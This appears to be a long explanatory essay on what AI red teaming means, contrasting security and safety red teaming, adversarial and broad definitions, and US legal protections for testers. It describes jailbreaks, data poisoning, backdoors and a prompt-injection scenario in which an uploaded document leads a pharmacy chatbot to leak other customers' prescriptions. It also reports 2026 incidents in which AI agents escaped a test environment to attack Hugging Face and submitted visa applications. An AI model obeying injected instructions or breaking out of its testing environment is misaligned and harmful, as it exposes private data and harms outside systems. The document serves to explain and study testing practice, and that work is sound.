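# What counts as AI red teaming: competing definitions and disputes over scope

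## What people mean when they say an AI model was red teamed

In artificial intelligence, red teaming is the practice of probing a model, or a product built on one, for ways it could fail, do harm or help someone with bad intentions. Developers report it when they release a new model, and governments ask for it, but people disagree about what the term covers. Some use it only for exercises in which testers play an adversary. Others apply it to a group looking for anything that might go wrong, to measuring what a model could help a criminal do, or to almost any check a developer runs before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which dedicated people search for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse through various methods", which is broad enough to include nearly all of these uses.

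Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game of the nineteenth-century Prussian army in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. During the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to judge the security of classified computer systems by simulating attackers, and the practice spread from there. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a cybersecurity red team as a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, to show the defenders (the blue team) what a successful attack would do and which defences work. Such a team might choose the payroll database as its objective, break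 into one weak machine and move from there to others. It might also send staff a deceptive email or try to get into the building if that is quicker. The exercise tests whether anyone notices the attack as well as whether the defences stop it.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security, Majumdar and colleagues recall. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to then. By that time the term already had a second military sense. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth used it for teaching officers to question their own side's assumptions, which did not have to involve an attack. Majumdar and colleagues take this critical thinking to be the original point of red teaming, and complain that AI developers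 have narrowed it to hunting for flaws in finished models. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also describes the origin as strategic rather than technical. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) want AI red teaming treated as a specialised descendant of cybersecurity red teaming. The history gives some support to each side, so it does little to settle what the term should mean.

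### The basic terms

A *model* is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 takes in text and produces text. The public usually uses models through a product, or *system*, which combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, a content filter and a connection to a company's records.

*Safeguards* are protections meant to stop people from misusing a model. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and controls on who may hold an account. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

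A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items, scored the same way for every model so that results can be compared. Unlike a human attacker, it does not adapt to the model's answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, therefore separates a system's safety under ordinary and plainly harmful prompts from its resistance to deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards. A good result on the first does not establish the second. A system that starts out less safe may also lose less safety under attack, and a system that does nothing is trivially safe.

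*Capability elicitation* means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, so that testers do not underestimate it. A model may refuse a chemistry question that it could answer, so testers often use a *helpful-only model*, a version without refusal training. Developers report such work in a *system card* (sometimes called a model card), the document they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. System cards are one of the main places where readers see the claim that a model was red teamed.

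### Four meanings, one chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a language model that the chain rents from a developer, and it can look up customers' prescriptions. Before launch, the chain announces that the chatbot "has been red teamed". At least four different things could have happened.

The first possibility is an *adversarial attack*, in which testers play someone with a motive, such as a man who wants to learn what his former wife is taking or a thief after card numbers. When one approach fails, they try another. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 practitioners in China. One of them, who worked for a firm that tests other companies' systems, described his job as "simulating adversarial hackers" to find problems in networks or systems.

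Or the chain may have chosen *open-ended harm discovery*, the search for harms that nobody listed in advance. It asks pharmacists, parents, teenagers and people who read the language poorly to use the chatbot for two weeks and write down whatever worries them. A mother asks about her child's fever and gets an adult dose. She wasn't attacking the chatbot, and no list of forbidden outputs included "adult dose for a child". A risk management expert interviewed by Ren and colleagues similarly compared the work to content moderation carried out in advance. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) gives the main objective of existing practice as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", which concerns breadth more than adversaries.

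For *capability elicitation*, the developer would give chemists a helpful-only version of the underlying model and ask them to find out how far it could take a novice towards making a poison. The chemists would be testing what the model is able to do, so it hardly matters whether the pharmacy's chatbot would answer such a question.

Finally, the announcement may refer to *any test before release*. For example, staff might run two thousand stored questions about drug interactions, count the wrong answers, and call this red teaming because it concerned safety and came before the launch. People do use the term this loosely. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked at a large social media platform, in a team of four that divided up a list of keywords and discussed only the words on it.

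A chatbot can do well in one of these exercises and badly in another. It may refuse to give private information to the former husband but still recommend the wrong dose for a child with a fever, and the chemists' report would contain no information about either. In all four cases, the chain could truthfully announce that its chatbot had been red teamed.

### How one definition holds several meanings

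The industry's own definition combines different meanings of red teaming. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) begins by noting a lack of clarity about the term, then defines it as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats".

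Each item on that list calls for a different kind of work. A harmful capability is something the model could do, such as giving expert help with a pathogen, and finding it takes capability elicitation. Harmful outputs are things the product says to people, which testers may find by attacking it or by using it in ways its makers did not foresee. Infrastructural threats concern the computers and data around the model, which cybersecurity red teams have traditionally tested. Because the definition joins the three with "or", a company that looked into only one of them has met it. The definition also doesn't require an adversary, only "probing" in a "structured process", which could be nearly any planned test. The Forum adds that the work "often" covers data, infrastructure and applications as well as model outputs, which means that it doesn't always.

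The four case studies that follow the definition support this. Microsoft had more than 20 specialists, from lawyers to security engineers, explore the raw GPT-4 model without Microsoft safeguards to find as many risks and failures as possible. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat, the product built on GPT-4, in weekly rounds on priority features and risks. OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts in fields from education to nuclear risk and gave them early versions of GPT-4, along with safeguards still under development. According to the case study, the result was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks.

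In Google DeepMind's case study, one language model wrote questions likely to provoke a bad answer, the company's Gopher model answered them, and a scoring program picked out the failures. The Forum reports that the various approaches generated about 500,000 questions. Anthropic instead spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts to find out whether its model could help someone cause harm by biological means.

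Red teaming exercises differ in what they count as a finding. In DeepMind's exercise, a single offensive reply counted as a failure. According to Anthropic's account, one alarming output is not enough to cause real-world harm, and a model would have to give precise and reliable information across many tasks before it added much to the danger. Anthropic also taught its experts to jailbreak the model, although the exercise was meant to assess capability, so a reader who knew only that jailbreaks were involved would probably have misunderstood what "red teamed" meant.

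### Five choices behind the word

Asking how an exercise was set up is therefore more useful than asking which of the four meanings its organisers had in mind. Definitions differ on five largely independent choices: what is tested, who the adversary is, what question the exercise should answer, which method is used, and who does the testing and why.

*The thing under test* may be a bare model, a finished product or something larger. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in one round and Bing Chat in another because, according to the case study, many risks depend on the application, so findings about the model do not simply carry over to the product. Majumdar and colleagues would begin red teaming before there is anything to test, with a team that asks whether the problem needs AI at all.

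Definitions differ on the role of *the adversary*. NIST's depends on one, while the Forum's never mentions one. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) falls in between. It had 225 people try to make a chatbot break its safety rules, with instructions that assigned each attempt a low, medium or high level of adversariality. Hostility was therefore something the exercise could vary rather than its defining feature.

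Red teaming exercises also differ in the question they try to answer. A team may only want to know whether a vulnerability exists, and stop at the first one it finds. It may instead measure how often attacks succeed and report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as having worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field traditionally sought descriptions of weaknesses and now increasingly wants such numbers, often without saying precisely what they measure. A team may also ask whether the model's output would help a real wrongdoer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare the model's help with what a motivated person could manage using ordinary web search. An experiment that makes this comparison is called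 an uplift study, and some uses of the term "red teaming" include it.

The method of red teaming may be a conversation, a program that writes attacks or a stored list of prompts. Weidinger and colleagues call red teaming an adaptive method that complements static benchmarks, which would rule out the stored list. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 automated and 38 manual. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some told people little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and classified the harms within it. Some engagements lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. They found that two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same class of harm may have instructions with almost nothing in common.

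These differences affect the results. Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, rewrote them into 45 versions and gave each version to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks in total on five target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the risk either very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between, and less often when the instructions defined the harm. Because the attacker was a model, the size of the effect may be different for people. Still, the study supports their claim that whoever writes the instructions partly decides beforehand what range of harms an exercise can find.

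*The tester and the purpose* are best considered together, because whoever pays for the test usually decides what the result is for. Microsoft used its own staff, while OpenAI used outsiders. In several of the organisations Ren and colleagues studied, the same people attacked the system and recommended the repairs. One interviewee recalled furious managers ordering a halt to the attacks because they wanted the blue team to win. An exercise meant to find things to fix can look identical on paper to one meant to reassure somebody, at least until the testers find a problem.

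The definition of red teaming matters because both governments and companies rely on the term. Developers use red teaming to give assurances to decision-makers and the public, as Weidinger and colleagues note, and regulators increasingly request or require it, although there is no consensus on how to do it. US Executive Order 14110 officially defined the term in October 2023 as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities. The same month, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned that inconsistent usage could mislead policymakers. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked NIST to define and distinguish the different types. The confusion extends to related terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* finds that current evaluations differ substantially in methods, purpose and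 terminology.

A health authority thinking of the former husband could order the pharmacy chain to have its chatbot red teamed. If the order does not specify which kind of red teaming, the chain can run its two thousand stored questions and truthfully report that it has complied.

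## Security red teaming and safety red teaming

The pharmacy chain could also comply by hiring professional hackers to test its network. They might never ask the chatbot a question. If they broke into the company's servers and reached the prescription records, they would have done what NIST's definition of a red team describes. This is *security red teaming*, in which testers imitate an attacker against a whole system, including the computers, data and staff around the model. In *safety red teaming*, testers try to get harmful output from a model, usually by writing prompts, and often need only an ordinary chat window. A team could do either one thoroughly without doing any of the other.

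### What each team would find

A security team starts with whatever someone might want to steal or tamper with. This includes the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model on his own machines without the developer's safeguards. It also includes the training data. An attacker who adds false material to it (*data poisoning*) may change what the model learns, and could plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or other input triggers it. The team would also closely examine the chatbot's connection to the prescription database, because the chatbot could leak the records it can fetch.

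A safety team would mostly read the chatbot's answers. For the pharmacy's product, the work might divide like this:

| What could go wrong | Security team | Safety team |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights | Tests for it, if the developer's computers are in scope | Misses it |
| Someone poisons the training data | Tests for it, on the same condition | Sees it only if bad answers happen to turn up |
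| A hidden trigger changes the chatbot's advice | Tests for it | Finds it only by luck |
| A stranger gets a customer's prescriptions out of the chatbot | Tests for it | Tests for it |
| The chatbot explains how to misuse a medicine | Usually ignores it | Tests for it |
| A parent gets an adult dose for a child | Ignores it | Finds it if testers ask ordinary questions |
| The chatbot gives some groups of customers worse advice | Ignores it | Finds it if someone thinks to compare |

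The condition in the first two rows matters in practice because security red teaming covers "the whole system" only as far as the contract allows. The chain rents its model, so the weights and training data sit on the developer's computers, and a firm hired by the chain would normally have no permission to attack those.

### CSET's case for a shared definition

In 2023, Georgetown's CSET argued that AI developers had borrowed the term "red teaming" from cybersecurity without keeping all of its meaning. Publicity about the experts who tested GPT-4 and about that summer's DEF CON contest had led people to associate red teaming with prompting. But wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its restrictions may not be hacking. According to CSET, some experts consider it closer to boundary testing or stress testing, in which engineers push software to the limits of what it can handle.

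The comparison with stress testing is only partly convincing. A stress test normally has no opponent, since engineers raise the load until something fails. Someone writing a jailbreak wants a particular result, reads the refusal and tries again, which is much more like an attack. But the comparison does fit the access involved, because the person writing prompts uses the same text box as every customer, and a successful jailbreak does not in itself give them control over the computers behind it.

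Even if jailbreaking were hacking in the full sense, CSET would still object to a definition built around prompts because it leaves out AI systems that don't take prompts, such as a model that flags suspicious card payments. It also leaves out stolen models, poisoned data and leaks through the plugins that connect a chatbot to other services. CSET therefore wants a shared definition, preferably one that covers both safety and security, and wants red teaming treated as one phase of a longer testing process. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out*, published the day after the president signed Executive Order 14110, likewise observed that the term's use in AI had expanded to include any programme that lets users see which prompts produce bad outputs.

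A broader definition may not fix this, because "covering" both kinds of testing could mean requiring both or merely allowing either. If the definition allows either, a company can do whichever one it has the staff for and say it has red teamed its model. The Frontier Model Forum's definition already permits this because it uses "or". CSET warns that a legal testing requirement without a common definition would be wide open to interpretation, and that a red-teamed model is not necessarily both safe and secure. But its remedy works only if companies must do both, or at least say which one they did.

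### What companies have said they do

By the time CSET wrote, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had each published an account of their AI red teams. According to CSET, all three described adversarial security testing of both applications that take prompts and the models underneath, so the prompt-only meaning of AI red teaming was never universal in the industry.

Google's account is organised around types of attack, from copying or stealing a model to planting a backdoor in it. NVIDIA's follows the whole development pipeline and includes tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure without touching the software. These exercises test whether people would know what to do, a long-standing concern of military red teams that prompting a model can't address.

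Microsoft's practice is harder to place on either side, since its work on GPT-4 involved both security engineers and lawyers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) is based on the company's later work. Majumdar and colleagues cite it for the observation that developers' approaches range from comprehensive security assessments to narrower evaluations of particular features. They also cite it when objecting that many current efforts neglect how a model's weakness would show up in a finished product.

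Company accounts like these describe an approach but don't establish how fully the company applied it to any given product. CSET welcomed the openness and added that other AI companies may lack the money and security talent to do the same.

### Testing the whole life cycle

Majumdar and colleagues would broaden what red teaming tests much more than CSET would. They separate *micro-level* red teaming, which tests the model, from *macro-level* red teaming, which covers a system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

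Some of this is recognisably security work. At the data stage, the red team considers poisoning and whether someone could identify people in supposedly anonymous records. During development, it examines the outside software libraries the product depends on, since an attacker who compromises one may get into everything built with it. Other parts belong to neither tradition, because customers could come to harm even if nobody breaks in and the model says nothing wrong. In the maintenance stage, the team asks whether the monitoring software raises so many false alarms that staff have stopped reading them. When the pharmacy retires its chatbot, the team would ask what customer data remains in old backups, and whether people who relied on the chatbot for advice will be confused by its replacement.

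Majumdar and colleagues have a mixed view of cybersecurity. They want AI red teams to draw on its decades of experience, including shared catalogues of how attackers behave. They also want a reporting system that notifies everyone affected by a flaw, because a weakness in one AI system often exists in others. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports tagged with the name of its Llama 3.3 model. Yet they say that cybersecurity co-opted red teaming as a strictly adversarial exercise, when it should be collaborative. They also concede that security practice may not transfer to AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and their failures depend so much on the people around them.

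This is sensible advice on reducing risk, but it is less persuasive as a definition. Majumdar and colleagues agree with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that red teaming is a subset of testing and evaluation, but a red team that reviews the business case, the rollback procedure and the notice to departing users does much of what a careful company would do under other names. If all of that counts, a company could say it had red teamed a system when it had only discussed backups.

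### Whether the two should stay apart

One reason to keep security and safety red teaming separate is that security failures are easier to agree on. If an outsider reads the prescription records, everyone in the company will agree that something has gone wrong. They may not agree on whether the chatbot should discuss the lethal dose of a painkiller with someone who says she is a nurse, and more testing cannot settle that, because it is a question about what the product ought to do. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society made a similar point to Axios in 2023, saying that red teams help when the problem is well defined, and that policymakers and companies had yet to decide what these models should be allowed to share.

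The *threat model*, meaning the account of who might cause harm and how, also differs. A security team imagines an intruder, while a safety team also has to consider people who aren't trying to defeat any safeguards, such as the mother with the feverish child. Testing for her case requires knowledge of medicine and of how worried parents phrase things, and knowing how to get into a server doesn't help. Majumdar and colleagues report research that found most company employees who do red teaming have limited proficiency in linguistic, social, historical, legal or ethical matters.

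Security and safety flaws also differ in how they are repaired. An engineer can often close a security hole by changing a line of code or removing a permission, and then check that it is closed. Retraining a model to stop giving adult doses makes the bad answer less likely, but the same question in different words may still produce it. HackerOne, which runs programmes for outside researchers to report flaws, treats the two kinds of work as needing separate rules. In January 2026 it published a set of legal assurances for AI research alongside its existing set for ordinary software, saying that AI testing often involves techniques and outcomes that fit badly into traditional ways of reporting vulnerabilities.

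The best argument on the other side comes from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. If the pharmacy's chatbot accepts uploaded documents, one could contain instructions to look up another customer's prescriptions and include them in the reply. The attack consists entirely of words, as in safety red teaming, but the result is a data breach, which security teams exist to prevent. A security tester who watched only the network might miss it because an authorised program was making an authorised request, and a safety tester checking for offensive or dangerous answers might miss it because the reply was polite and merely listed some prescriptions. The repair could also come from either field, since the developer might train the model to ignore such instructions, or the pharmacy chain might limit the chatbot to the records of the customer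 who has logged in.

The problem grows with *agents*, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Majumdar and colleagues describe an agent as part of several feedback loops at once, with people, other agents and its surroundings, and argue that some weaknesses exist only in those interactions. Testing each component separately would not reveal them.

Events in 2026 also blurred the line between security and safety red teaming by showing that a model's bad behaviour, which is the safety team's subject, can itself be an intrusion into someone else's computers. That summer, OpenAI's agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (November 2026). Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State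 Department's website during tests, according to a *New York Times* report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Neither account mentions prompt injection, so they are not evidence about that technique.

For a product that can act or fetch data, it makes little sense to have one team that understands the model and another that understands the system if neither looks at the other's half. But security and safety red teaming have merged only in the fourth row of the table and in part of the rows above it. A wrong dose for a child, with no attacker and nothing stolen, is still an error but not a security flaw, and no advance in agents will change that. The distinction matters because some legal protections for testers depend on it.

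### Who the law protects

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, and one current exemption covers good-faith security research. A Justice Department policy protects security researchers from charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects organisations that share information for cybersecurity purposes.

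All three protections depend on the word "security" or a closely related term. In 2023 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out that they might therefore not cover much of what people were starting to call AI red teaming. Someone who writes prompts to see whether a chatbot discriminates, gets sums wrong or gives harmful advice is testing whether it behaves as its developer intended. It was unclear whether that counted as security research, and the Center asked government agencies either to say that it did or to extend the protections.

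IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) had already reported an attempt to fill the gap, a petition by Jonathan Weiss for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The request grew as others joined it. In August 2024, the Copyright Office met with a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, a group of industry experts that campaigns for legal protection of security research. The academics and the Council's memorandum, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), supports an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI, "not limited to security or safety". The NTIA, a federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, also favoured enabling such research.

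In October 2024, the Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for AI research from the DMCA's anti-hacking provisions, and news outlets described that research differently. IPWatchdog called it AI security research, while Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* called it bias research. The rule itself uses the term "trustworthiness" research, which Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes as including work on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output.

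The Register, Shira Perlmutter, may recommend an exemption only where section 1201 itself hinders lawful uses. She concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies that control online platforms, so an exemption from the statute would not have helped them. The refusal did not rest on any view that bias matters less than security. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Office as saying that the decision was not a comment on the research, which fell outside the section's scope.

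*A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, reports that the Office found three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreaks or prompt injection to get past a model's guardrails, opening a new account after a ban, and evading limits on how fast a user may send requests. The finding applies only to this statute, but it is consistent with the view of the experts who compared jailbreaking to stress testing. The Center is not a neutral source, since Harley Geiger, who co-wrote its account, had represented the Council at the August meeting. But he had hoped for an exemption, and the account says plainly that he did not get one.

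The existing exemption may cover a researcher who breaks encryption to look for a security flaw in an AI product, but on the Center's reading it probably doesn't cover one who breaks the same encryption to find out whether the product treats women worse than men. The legal risk would then depend on the researcher's purpose, even if the technique were identical. Other anti-hacking laws might still apply to either researcher.

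Perlmutter's diagnosis matches one that researchers themselves had made. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. They noted that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. If account bans are the main obstacle, companies could remove much of it without a change in the law.

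Some have begun to protect good-faith testers, within limits. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes the January assurances as clear authorisation to test AI systems in good faith. An organisation that adopts them exempts researchers from some of its terms of service and supports them if a third party brings a claim. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the assurances apply only to AI systems the organisation owns or controls. If the pharmacy chain adopted them, a tester would have its permission to probe the chatbot, but probably not to do anything to the rented model that the developer's terms forbid.

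Developers' terms vary. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith security research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. A researcher looking for biased medical advice would meet that definition only if Anthropic considers bias a vulnerability. OpenAI has a separate programme for safety and misuse, to which researchers can apply.

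Lobbying has continued. HackerOne's comments on the US government's AI Action Plan asked for safe harbors letting independent researchers disclose flaws in AI models without fear of legal consequences. Hacking Policy Council's *What We Do* lists a submission on the same plan in March 2025 and a letter that July in favour of renewing the 2015 information-sharing law. According to CNA, as of November 2026 that law was due to expire the following month, so even people whose work is plainly cybersecurity could lose one of their protections.

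The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of copyright exemptions. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) asked it to renew the exemption for security research. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will need fresh evidence. Security researchers can therefore expect to keep theirs until 2030. The Office has sorted the proposed new exemptions and the medical device exemption into ten classes. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit their evidence.

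On 4 October 2026 President Trump created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. The Hacking Policy Council has asked the task force to protect "legitimate security research" and to consult the people who do it. That phrase is narrower than the one the Council used in 2024. The Council may not have changed its mind, since its website still names AI red teaming and good-faith security research as separate activities that deserve a friendlier legal environment. But none of the six filings it lists for 2026 mentions an exemption for AI research in its title.

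## Whether red teaming needs an adversary

A security red team always has an adversary, because its job is to imitate one. People disagree about whether safety red teaming needs one. On the narrow definition, a test is red teaming only if someone is trying to make the system fail. On the broad definition, the term also covers ordinary people using a product and open-ended searches for anything that might go wrong, because many harms happen without an attacker. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot could give the wrong dose to a mother asking how much medicine to give her feverish child.

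In December 2024, CSET held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. The participants generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial testing methods, and acknowledged that the field had no best practices for it (CSET, 2025). In the kind of exercise CSET describes, every tester takes the role of the adversary. The organisers tell the testers what the model is not supposed to do, and the testers try one strategy after another to make it do that.

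In a footnote, CSET adds that some red teamers and researchers disagree, arguing that red teaming does not always require adversarial methods because the term has come to include safety testing in which nobody emulates an adversary. This argument rests on how people now use the term, so someone who prefers the narrow definition could answer that those people are misusing it.

CSET leans towards the narrow definition. It recommends supplementing red teaming with beta testing, in which a small group of users tries a product before its public release, and calls beta testing "more open-ended than red-teaming". Under the broad definition, a beta test would count as red teaming. But CSET also supports red teaming exercises that are open to the public, partly because they involve users who otherwise have few ways to say how a model behaves. That is also a good reason to hold a beta test, so it's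 unclear how CSET would distinguish the two.

### Playing an attacker and trying to cause a failure

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "adversarial". A tester may play an adversary, such as the former husband who wants to see his ex-wife's prescriptions, or she may simply want the system to fail, whatever role she plays. CSET's footnote conflates the two when it moves from testing that does not emulate an adversary to testing that does not use adversarial methods. A tester who typed the mother's question word for word, hoping to get a dangerous dose, would be trying to make the chatbot fail without imitating anyone hostile.

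Weidinger and colleagues use the second meaning. They call red teaming adversarial because the tester intends to elicit undesirable behaviour, which distinguishes it from innocuous use. The tester may imitate malicious people or look for harmful answers to questions that seem harmless. They say they adopt the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which mentions no adversary, but then describe red teaming as an umbrella term for methods that probe a system adversarially.

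In one exercise, participants attacked a chatbot while pretending to use it for an everyday purpose, such as looking something up. At the most adversarial level, they could beg, threaten, persuade or trick it.

One difficulty with this view is that a transcript doesn't show intent. The mother and the tester would type the same sentence and could get the same answer. A reader would need to know what the organisers had asked the tester to do to tell whether the conversation was part of a red teaming exercise.

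Intent also complicates the judging. Weidinger and colleagues had other participants decide whether the chatbot had broken its rule. In some conversations, the chatbot followed the rule at first but later produced harmful content, and some judges blamed the attacker for forcing or tricking it. They could not have blamed the user in the same way for the adult dose, because that user had asked politely.

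### Two exercises that stretched the term

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described an exercise with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Feffer and colleagues reprint the 169-word instructions. The workers' goal was to make the AI behave badly and say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The organisers suggested some topics, such as other cultures or help with a bank robbery, and encouraged workers to invent their own. Workers needed no expertise and were given no definition of harm, and a session lasted about half an hour.

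Ganguli and colleagues collected more than 38,000 attacks from a few hundred people. They found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types they tested showed no such trend. Weidinger and colleagues note that the people who judged the attacks often disagreed about whether one had succeeded.

In this exercise, Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to make the model fail, but they didn't play the part of an enemy. A cybersecurity red team might try to reach a payroll database, whereas the crowdworkers could succeed by getting the model to be rude. One suggested topic was leading the model off the subject until it said something inappropriate and unhelpful.

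Even so, many of the workers behaved like wrongdoers. Weidinger and colleagues sorted a sample of 3,767 of these conversations by subject, and just over half fell into three groups: requests for help with malicious acts, creative writing and sexually explicit material, and crime. The workers had open-ended instructions but didn't spread their attempts evenly across subjects. Weidinger and colleagues gave their own participants detailed instructions, assigning each a rule to break, and found that this gave no less coverage.

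The contest at DEF CON in August 2023 stretched the term differently, by counting a wrong answer to a maths problem as a success. Over three days, members of the public tested eight models from leading AI developers. In a sample of 3,883 conversations from the contest, Weidinger and colleagues assigned 359 (about 9 percent) to a group about maths. They assigned only seven of the sampled Anthropic conversations and one of their own to that group. The largest groups in the DEF CON sample concerned how the models had been trained (a group that also contained many refusals), personal and financial data, and passwords and online accounts.

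An enemy would rarely gain much from a wrong sum, but the contestants were trying to get one, so their attempts were adversarial in Weidinger and colleagues' sense. A contestant who talked the model out of a correct answer learned how easily people can mislead it. But if the model got the sum wrong at the first attempt, an ordinary accuracy test would have found the same weakness.

NIST ran a pilot exercise in autumn 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. The exercise was a capture-the-flag contest, a common format in hacking, and the top scorers formed the red team for a later event at a security conference. The format was adversarial,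 but revealing spoilers is an ordinary product defect. If intent is all that matters, any deliberate attempt to produce a defect counts as red teaming.

### What attackers tend to miss

The argument for the broad definition is that models can cause harm when nobody is attacking them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* argues that people who picture a threat as a malicious actor often neglect structural harms, such as models reinforcing racial stereotypes or marginalising dialects. It cites, as an example, Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models assigned speakers of African-American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of Standard American English. A person could be treated this way just for writing as she normally does.

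Hofmann and colleagues found harms of this kind through a deliberate search, but a tester who is thinking like a criminal is unlikely to look for them.

Weidinger and colleagues have more direct evidence. Alongside the three red teaming samples, they sorted 3,165 conversations that real users had flagged because a chatbot behaved in an undesired way. About 30 percent of the flagged conversations concerned advice and recommendations, compared with about 1 percent of their own red teaming conversations and roughly half a percent of those from Anthropic and from DEF CON. Another 426 flagged conversations were about software or image analysis, compared with 12 in the three red teaming samples combined.

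The comparison has weaknesses. The conversations involved different models, and differences in style may have affected the sorting. Users may also flag a reply because it is useless rather than harmful. Weidinger and colleagues had told their participants which rules to break, so those conversations were bound to cluster around other subjects. Still, the workers in Anthropic's exercise could choose almost any topic, and they hardly ever chose the one that users complained about most.

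I would not conclude from this that ordinary use should count as red teaming.

Developers have to learn from ordinary use. Someone who holds the narrow definition, that red teaming requires an adversary, can accept this and recommend a beta test or a good complaints system. The narrow definition becomes dangerous when a company treats red teaming as its only safety testing, because then nobody looks for problems an attacker wouldn't think of.

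Interviews with practitioners suggest that searching and attacking are easy to combine. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 20 of the 22 interviewees saw red teaming as exploring a vast space of possible prompts, and two saw it as detecting inappropriate content. The 20 were looking for successful attacks, although "exploration" sounds like the broad definition. All the interviewees had a background in computer science and 15 were PhD students, so doctors or social workers might have answered differently.

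### How instructions change what an attacker finds

If the tester's intent comes from the organisers, then it matters how much their instructions affect the results. This is what Feffer and colleagues set out to measure. Their review of 228 exercises and methods cannot settle whether red teaming needs an adversary, because they defined it as adversarial probing at the outset. The thirteen dimensions on which they compared the instructions are:

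- how specific the subject is, how long the instructions are, and whether they contain examples or definitions of harm
- the expertise required, the system under attack and how testers reach it, the rules of conduct, and the tester's role
- how organisers evaluate results, what form reports must take, the limits on time and resources, whether testers work simultaneously, and what they receive for it

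Organisers also instruct human testers and AI attackers differently. They often forbid human testers from certain actions, such as deleting data, but commonly tell an AI attacker that no ethical or legal limits apply, because its safety training might otherwise stop it from attacking.

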